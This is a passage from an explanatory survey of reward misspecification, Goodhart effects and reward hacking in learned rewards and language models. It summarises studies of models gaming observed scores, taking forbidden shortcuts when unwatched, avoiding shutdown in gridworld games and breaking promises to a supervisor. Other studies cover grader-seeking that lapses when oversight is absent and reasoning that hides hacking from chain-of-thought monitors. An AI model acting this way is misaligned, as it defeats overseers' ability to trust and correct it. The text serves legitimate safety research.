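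The method failed when the people stood in a different place. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from them that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The robot also had trouble with a goal that its model did include. People who wanted the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, so single demonstrations looked noisy. The robot inferred the right goal when it used all twelve demonstrations together.

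Bobu and colleagues also let people correct the robot by pushing it while it moved. There was no time for the full calculation, so the robot compared the push $u$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features it knew about by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose a straight push of 3 units would lower the arm as much as the person did. If she used 3.1 units, she was probably trying to lower it. If she used 5 units, mostly sideways, $\hat\beta$ is about 26 times smaller than for the 3.1-unit push, and she was probably trying to do something else, such as straightening the cup. In that case the robot changes its goal only slightly, or not at all.

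Another twelve people tried this cautious robot and one that learned from every push with fixed confidence. When they corrected something that neither robot's goals could represent, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. The two robots did not differ significantly when their goals could represent the correction. People reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding them.

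These were simple movements with a handful of features. Bobu and colleagues say that a richer set of hypotheses will often contain a wrong goal that explains a person's behaviour well, and they regard this as a fundamental limitation. More varied data make such a fit less likely. A low $\beta$ also doesn't show whether the robot lacks the right goal or has the wrong model of how people act.

The example of Alice's paper shows the same weakness. The noisy-optimal model also inferred the noise level, but that estimate gave no warning for the first six days, because someone who doesn't care would also wait. The noise estimate can reveal the error only once the behaviour stops fitting the wrong goal.

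Detecting an error that fits all the data, or that all the judges share, requires outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality are enough to estimate the shared error, provided the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They tried this on maths problems, where the correct answer can serve as one of the measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and two learned judges they considered as outside measures tended to rank the answers in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

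## What happens when an almost correct objective is optimised

Training a policy on a learned reward can produce bad outcomes even when outside evidence shows that the reward differs very little from the true one on average. That average weights each situation by how often it appeared in the data, but an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, and a rare outcome that the learned reward badly overrates can score very high.

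### Small errors everywhere, large errors somewhere

A reward that is nearly right *everywhere* does little harm. If it is within $u$ of the true reward at every step, it misjudges any policy's total by at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. At worst it overrates the chosen policy by that much and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{2u}{1-\gamma}$$

With $u=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 0.2. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the total discounted reward can reach 10, so few people would worry about a loss of 0.2.

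A test on held-out data measures only the average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, examines when a low average error guarantees low regret. It does if the data cover every action in every state and the average error is low enough, but the required error can be very small. If a state-action pair makes up a share $d$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error as large as $\varepsilon/d$ on that pair. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data, the inequality above guarantees regret below 1 only if the average error is below one in 20 million.

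Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward to stay within that error and still produce a policy with high regret. For example, suppose a terrible policy puts every towel in the toaster, and what it does makes up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. If the learned reward gives all of those actions the maximum value and is correct everywhere else, its average error is still below $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of the reward's range, but the toaster policy is optimal under it. Changing the data may not help, because if there are 1,000 terrible policies and no two ever take the same action in the same state, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of any dataset.

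This proves that such a reward can exist, but not that training would produce it. A network trained without examples of a towel in a toaster might still give one a sensible score.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising a proxy with less contrived errors eventually lowers the true reward. They generated grids, trees and random environments, made proxies by mixing each true reward with a second random one, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they generated the errors, and the errors in a learned reward may be different.

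Karwowski and colleagues explain this effect geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces and corners, and a reward is a direction in that space. Moving in the direction of a slightly wrong proxy reward usually increases the true reward at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, which may reduce the true reward. Some corner is always optimal, so a small change in the reward's direction may leave the optimal policy unchanged or move it to a different corner. The researchers use this geometry to calculate when to stop training, but the calculation requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

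### What a penalty for change can repair

RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where $r$ is the learned score and $\eta$ the price of moving. Let $\eta=1$, and suppose that ordinary answers score 0. The original model gives one harmful answer once in a billion times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 25. On the original model's answers, the average error is 25 billionths. But the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and therefore gives it 99% of the time. If the answer had scored 10, the policy would have given it only about once in 45,000 times.

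The penalty therefore protects against moderate overrating but not against extreme overrating of something rare. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch between error and regret can still occur with this kind of regularisation. It can arise when the original model gives very bad answers a low but non-zero probability, as one would expect of a well-behaved model.

The tail of the error distribution determines whether extreme overrating is common enough to matter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls off slowly as they get larger. Suppose one answer in a trillion is overrated by a million points. A model that gives such answers once in 10,000 times raises its average score by 100, yet its divergence from the original model is less than 0.002. The other 9,999 answers are no better or worse than before, so true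 quality hardly changes. The paper proves that with heavy tails the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the opposite happens. True quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03, which is a very poor trade-off for an optimiser. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

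A different penalty can close part of the gap. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes rare answers common. For a reward error $e$, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\;\le\;\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}(e^2)}$$

so a policy with a small chi-squared divergence can't run into errors much larger than those on the original data. For the policy that gives the harmful answer 99% of the time, the usual divergence is about 20 and the chi-squared one is in the hundreds of millions. The price is that a strict limit also excludes good answers that the original model rarely gave.

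One can also change the reward by scoring each option at the low end of its plausible range. Say one towel fold has earned 0.8 on average over a thousand attempts, and another has earned 0.9 over two. A plain optimiser picks the second, while a pessimistic one picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guarantees for plain optimisation need data that cover every policy, but a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model needed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, whereas policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without it. Pessimism relies on the plausible range containing the true value, which it may not if the range comes from an ensemble whose members share errors.

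Real training also stops well short of the optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect the policy after a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping training from getting stuck on it. The once-in-a-billion answer is therefore a serious danger to a system that finds the true maximum of its objective, but much less dangerous to one that takes a limited number of small steps from where it began.

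### The plumber who never arrives

Better coverage would fix the errors described so far. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that even unlimited comparisons would not fix, because it comes from what people have in mind when they choose.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a plumber's day. Waiting for a call earns 0, driving to the customer earns −1, and fixing the leak earns $M$. The plumber can choose "move" or "stay":

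| State | True reward | If she chooses "move" | If she chooses "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | Drives with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise still waiting | Still waiting |
| Driving | −1 | Fixes the leak | Still driving |
| Fixing | $M$ | Back to waiting | Back to waiting |

Let $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. If she always moves, she waits 100 steps on average, drives for one and repairs for one. That cycle earns 99 in 102 steps, an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon) \approx 0.97$ per step, which is the best possible.

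Now someone compares two short clips, one ending with the plumber on the road and the other with her still by the phone. Most people would prefer the first, although driving costs money and waiting doesn't, because they can see a repair is coming. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming people judge a clip by its rewards plus the *value* of the state where it ends, meaning how much better or worse the future looks from there. Being on the road saves an average wait of 100 steps worth 0.97 each, so driving is worth 97.1 more than waiting, and fixing is worth 99.0 more.

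The standard learner, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula, assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, so it attributes the whole preference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

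| State | True reward | Learned reward (setting waiting to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | −1 | 97.1 |
| Fixing | 100 | 99.0 |

Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns only 1.9 per step because the plumber spends most of it waiting. The optimal policy is to drive forever without arriving, which earns 97.1. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can achieve.

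Even a learned reward that mixes 97% true reward with 3% value would keep her driving, since the threshold here is just over 2% value. If calls came every second step, the threshold would rise to about 58%, because she would lose little by going back to waiting. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive: the system can't return often to the states people really want, and it can linger in a state that is useful only as a step towards them.

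Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it does no harm because it subtracts the value of the state being left. Under shaping, staying on the road would bring no extra reward, whereas the learned reward function gives a reward for driving at every step.

In an earlier experiment on Atari games, one agent trained on a learned reward did something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from professionals' transcripts. It could earn reward indefinitely by repeatedly getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, without moving on to the longer periods that lead to a cure. A company would notice and fix this, but would then have to find the next loophole. The theorem covers only the three-state example,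 and real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Leaving something out

A designer might instead forget part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with $L$ attributes that people value and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase all the attributes at once.

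In one example, the designers of a site that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so true utility is 16. The designers set the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. As it shifts resources towards these two, true utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The system continues past this point because revenue plus engagement can still increase. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, which lowers true utility to about 14.1, less than at the start.

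The loss is limited here because no attribute goes below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under these assumptions:

- People always want more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up resources.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set.) Diminishing returns can produce this.
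- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot pushes its objective as high as it will go, and nobody changes the objective.

Neither the choice of attributes nor the optimisation algorithm makes a difference. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the robot could fully optimise some incomplete objective and still keep returning to states above a fixed level of utility.

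Relaxing the last assumption changes the result. If people keep replacing the objective with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment, each round of optimisation can be guaranteed to improve things, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can respond or destroy resources for nothing. If it might, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. A robot can also avoid the loss by leaving all unmentioned attributes unchanged, though it's hard to see how it could do this without knowing what they are. Combining frequent updates with this restriction leads to the best possible state.

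### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much broader claim in the essay *Value is Fragile*. A future that isn't shaped by a detailed and reliable copy of human values, he argues, will contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind with nearly all of our values except boredom, which spends eternity replaying a single optimised experience. Another mind has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels the joy of discovery without discovering anything. Yudkowsky does add a qualification: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Some omissions would be survivable. (Others might be worse than worthless, if they led to suffering.)

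Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, isn't convinced by Yudkowsky's argument. She points out that his examples leave out a value entirely, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils, and machine learning doesn't usually fail that way. A network trained on faces produces something much more facelike than a written description would, and a learned account of human flourishing might be similarly close to the real thing. She also thinks the argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of a world that can modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence.

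Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports Yudkowsky on omissions, but it doesn't cover an objective that gives every value roughly the right weight. The recommendation site shows how much that matters. Here is what full optimisation does when the objective includes diversity and well-being but gives them too little weight:

| Weight on diversity and well-being (correct weight: 1) | True utility after full optimisation (maximum: 20) |
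|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 19.97 |

For the site, an error of 10% loses almost no value, as Grace would expect, but the plumber lost everything to an error of 3%. The site's options form a smooth curve, so a slightly wrong objective leads to a slightly wrong mix. The plumber's options have corners, so a slightly wrong objective can lead to a very different choice. A small STARC distance between the two rewards is enough to keep worst-case regret low, and *STARC* (2023) proves that it is also necessary. How small it has to be depends on the environment, and nobody knows whether the long-run future is more like the site or the plumber.

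Fluri and colleagues' result weakens Grace's analogy with faces. A network that generates typical faces stays near its training data, but a search for the image that a network scores highest may not. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues used such searches to find unrecognisable images that networks classified with high confidence. The analogy therefore holds best for systems that imitate good outcomes or optimise only mildly.

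The most direct formal support for Yudkowsky comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an objective that scores only outcomes, fixed before a very capable agent learns about its environment. For the result to be safe, the objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

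Here $v$ is the safety threshold, $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$, and $q$ is roughly how well things go when the agent optimises an arbitrary objective. The number $p$ is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about. If most outcomes are usually out of reach, the designer has to specify a great many acceptable ones.

The paper predicts that the requirement will be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, but this estimate depends heavily on the inputs. With $v=0.5$, $q=0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Grace's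 argument depends on learned objectives generalising better than this extension allows.

The same paper proves that even a crude objective can improve on doing nothing if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, and it leaves open what happens when people keep updating the objective. The theorems that predict disaster therefore apply only when optimisation is strong and the objective stays fixed. Grace disputes the assumption that the objective stays fixed. The race she describes between correction and influence resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the robot must not outpace the people correcting it. Their guarantee also requires that the robot never interfere with those corrections, although a capable system with a fixed objective would have a reason to interfere.

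## Errors in learned rewards and inferred goals of language models

Developers routinely train language models on imperfect rewards, so these models provide plenty of evidence about the effects of the resulting errors. Researchers can also work in reverse, starting with a trained model and trying to infer its goal from its answers.

### Where the true reward peaks

Measuring how far a learned reward has drifted from what people want normally requires asking people about each new batch of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell along regular curves.

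Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The fitted curves for picking the best of $n$ answers and for reinforcement learning were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Both are fitted separately for each method. The peaks are at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

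If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at 1.25, when the system picks the best of about 1,400 answers by proxy score. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a higher proxy score but a true reward of only 1.16. The true reward peaked higher with larger proxies. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from that model, so it worked much like stopping early.

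In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a gold reward to test a repair method. Ordinary training on the proxy left the model with a gold score of 3.52 and a proxy score 1.86 points higher. Adding the usual penalty cut the gap to 1.42 and raised the gold score to 3.78, as one would expect if the unpenalised run had gone past its peak gold score.

### Loops instead of laps

Much recent training replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This removes the errors of learning a reward from people but brings back the errors of writing one by hand.

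In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on nine small grid games they adapted from a 2017 safety benchmark. In five of the games, the score the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer intended. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves.

| Game | What the designer intended | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden score | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed / hidden score |
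|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | Water the plants instead of making them look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | Avoid moves that can't be undone | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race | Complete laps of the track | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Accept being shut down | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

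In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini eventually stepped on and off a single arrow tile to collect its reward, even after writing that it was going back and forth. Qwen got an excellent hidden score in the shutdown game by accident, because it mistook the tile that can shut it down for an item to collect. It walked into the tile and then concluded that it must have picked the item up.

The models may have failed because nobody told them what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race with another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without that instruction. They conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so missing information explains a good deal of the failure in this game.

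They then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed scores of four games. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both measures. After training, the two scores diverged. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, though that run stopped before converging. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached about 22 observed and almost 0 hidden.

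Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore. The models could read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, so they never tried the safer route, and GRPO can only strengthen what the model tries. Several fixes didn't help:

- Crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two changed nothing.
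- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. The Thinking model's laps earned an observed score of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the smaller models got from going back and forth, so training would have favoured laps only slightly even if a smaller model had discovered them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut scores higher when the supervisor is absent, so a perfect optimiser would take it too. Training did work at every model size in Distributional Shift, a game about coping with a changed layout, where the observed score is also the one the designer cares about.

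### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. As in Bob's case, the same observations fit two goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes between these goals by changing what the model believes about the grader.

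In one experiment, researchers write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. One copy of a model trains on these, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't just imitate a described behaviour. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

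The opposing preference matters. In an early version that described one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The final version therefore always sets the grader against another authority. Let $p_1$ be how often the model's code has a certain feature when the grader prefers it and the other authority opposes it, and $p_2$ how often when the two preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

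$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law.

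Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

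Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version retrained in this way. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the retrained version.

They limit their claims to the tasks they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not reproduce the trend. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore doesn't always make a model follow its grader, but Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison what makes a model do so.

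A model can also follow the grader without exploiting it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. This model is *reward-seeking* but isn't *reward hacking*. A boat that spins in circles for points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the Olmo result doesn't support this. The practical worry is that a competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight and stops when it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

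### Why a rare strategy can spread

Reward-seeking might start out rare and still take over. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours grow during training with GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of attempts and scores $A$ above the group's average, on a normalised scale, then each batch of training raises its log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta=k\,p\,A$$

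where $k$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gets a push of $0.02k$, less than the $0.05k$ for a behaviour in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1. As the rarer one spreads, its push grows. A behaviour that never appears gets no push, which is why the gridworld models couldn't learn a route they never tried. The report found that this combination predicted changes better than the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning did.

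By the same arithmetic, a variety of tasks might favour reward-seeking. Suppose each batch comes from one of 100 kinds of task, chosen at random. Each kind has its own trick, which appears in 10% of attempts at it. Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that appears in only 1% of attempts, but in every kind of task. Suppose also that practising this strategy on one task strengthens it on the others. If the tricks and the general strategy all have the same advantage $A$, a given trick gains $0.001kA$ per batch on average, while the general strategy gains $0.01kA$. With only five kinds of task, a given trick would gain $0.02kA$ and grow faster than the general strategy.

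*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a toy model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. If the toy model is right about variety, this is a problem for developers, because the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on a wider range of situations. Such training exposes a trick that works in only one place, but not a reward-seeker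 that correctly guesses the grader's preferences everywhere.

### Recovering a reward from a finished model

If training can leave a model with an unintended goal, it would be useful to infer that goal from the model. IR3, the repair method of Beigi and colleagues, uses IRL to do this. It needs samples from the model before and after RLHF, but not the reward model used during RLHF.

It begins with the formula for the best policy under a penalty, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$, and solves it for the reward:

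$$r(x,y)=\eta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\eta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. If training made one answer eight times as common and left another's frequency unchanged, the first answer's reward must be about $2.1\eta$ higher.

1. For each prompt, the researchers collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original.
2. A new network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score of the five. The unknown last term cancels because all five answers share a prompt. The scores this network learns are the recovered reward, in units of $\eta$.
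3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable features, splits each score into contributions. One feature might respond to needless caveats and another to refusals.
4. The researchers supply 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking. For each feature, they compare its average contribution on these examples, $\bar H_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

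$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

5. They flag features that raise the reward on the hacked examples and have $H_i$ above 2. If caveats usually add 0.1 to the score with a standard deviation of 0.2, but add 0.7 on the hacked examples, then $H_i$ is 3.

Beigi and colleagues tested the recovery on models trained with five known reward models. Across the five, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs of answers. New models trained on the recovered rewards produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of the original trained models 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. (The paper's introduction is rosier than its tables, with a correlation of at least 0.89 throughout and win rates within 2 points of 50%.)

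In the experiment on answer length, IR3 flagged 22 features, including elaboration, restatement and padding with lists. In the three settings tested, the flagged part of the reward ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the proxy reward alone.

The repair retrains the model on the recovered reward while penalising the flagged features. The gap between proxy and gold scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold score rose from 3.52 to 4.38. In a separate test, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and slightly more of the harmful ones than before. These improvements show that the flagged features mattered.

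Two papers before IR3 also inferred the rewards of language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2024) recovered rewards from models trained to avoid toxic text. The best of these rewards predicted human preferences with over 80% accuracy, but they were only partially identifiable. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this with Bayesian IRL, which infers a distribution over rewards. It narrows the distribution over several rounds of evidence and flags unfamiliar prompts where the inferred goal can't be trusted. Unlike IR3's single reward, a distribution shows how uncertain the inference is, though as with the walker at the junction, a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the inferred goal is right.

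### Putting the reward into words

A developer who is still training a model can see the score each answer received, which gives her better evidence than the answers alone. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) use the answers and their scores to produce a description in plain English.

Researchers trained three open models on deliberately wrong rewards for three tasks. One reward favoured answers over the stated word limit. Another, for judging pairs of responses that people liked equally, favoured whichever response came from Google's Gemini. The third favoured programs that passed some of their tests but not all. By the end of training, the models did what these rewards favoured 87% of the time on average, but their written reasoning rarely showed it. A model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times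 as much. Another language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the wrong rewards.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy trains the model twice. During the first run, they save its answers to 50 questions every ten steps, along with the scores. They pick the five questions whose scores varied most and have a language model propose eight descriptions of the reward. They show each description to the untrained model and keep the one that raises its score the most. They then restart training from the beginning, including the description for half of the attempts. They compute the updates as if the description were absent, so the model learns to mention the reward in its reasoning without a reminder.

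Afterwards, reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution" appeared, and the monitor flagged 85% instead of 18%. Its score for detecting hacking, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also accounts for false alarms, rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Its score for identifying which reward a model had trained on rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

The models mostly went on hacking because the reward still favored it, though the rate fell from 87% to 79%. Most of that drop came from one model on the word-limit task, whose rate fell from 100% to 45%. The method exposes flaws in the reward, which people then have to fix.

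### What an auditor may conclude

Ambiguity and misspecification both recur when the agent is a language model. Yan and Hewitt's judging task contains an example of ambiguity. They also trained models on the *correct* reward, which favoured equal scores because people had liked the two responses equally. The inferred description called for scores as close to a tie as possible, "regardless of response quality". This description fits the data perfectly because every pair was a tie, but it would be a bad rule for judging a good response against a bad one. The monitor read reasoning based on this description and flagged models that had learned the correct behaviour.

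That error was a false alarm, but the same ambiguity can produce false assurance. Suppose an auditor used IR3 on the copy of the late o3 checkpoint that had read about a grader that rewards honesty. This copy kept its promise 91% of the time, so the recovered reward would probably favour honesty and would predict further behaviour of this kind well. But another copy of the same checkpoint, which had read the opposite documents, broke its promise 87% of the time. More samples from the first copy wouldn't help the auditor, because that copy's belief about the grader stays the same in all of them.

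Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, but argue that IR3 needs only a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour. Such a reward is enough to find padding and needless refusals, but not to predict what the model will do when something that was constant in the samples changes. The term $\log Z(x)$ is a small example of this problem, because IR3 can compare two answers to one prompt but can't show whether the model's goal favours one prompt over another. This hardly matters for a chatbot, which doesn't choose its prompts, but it can matter more for an agent, which can often influence the situation it will face next.

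The behavioural model is also idealised, because IR3's formula describes a policy that has fully optimised its penalised reward, while real training stops earlier. Rare behaviour is also hard to detect in any sample. The harmful answer with a learned score of 10 in the previous section ended up with a frequency of about 1 in 45,000, so it would appear roughly once among the 50,000 pairs of answers that IR3 used when it was most accurate.

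IR3 also relies on labelled examples, so it can flag only features that stand out in hacking someone has already found. Beigi and colleagues list this as a limitation. Any other exploit counts as part of the "clean" reward, and if the developers retrain the model on that reward, they will reinforce the exploit while their own measurements improve.

An auditor can therefore rely more on finding a problem in a recovered reward than on finding none. She can test a flagged feature by removing it and seeing whether the answers improve, as Beigi and colleagues did. If she finds no problems, she can conclude only that the model acts as if it had acceptable goals on prompts like those sampled. To conclude more, she would have to suspect a particular rival goal and then change something that distinguishes it from the acceptable one, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader's preferences.

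## Whether uncertainty about the goal keeps a system correctable

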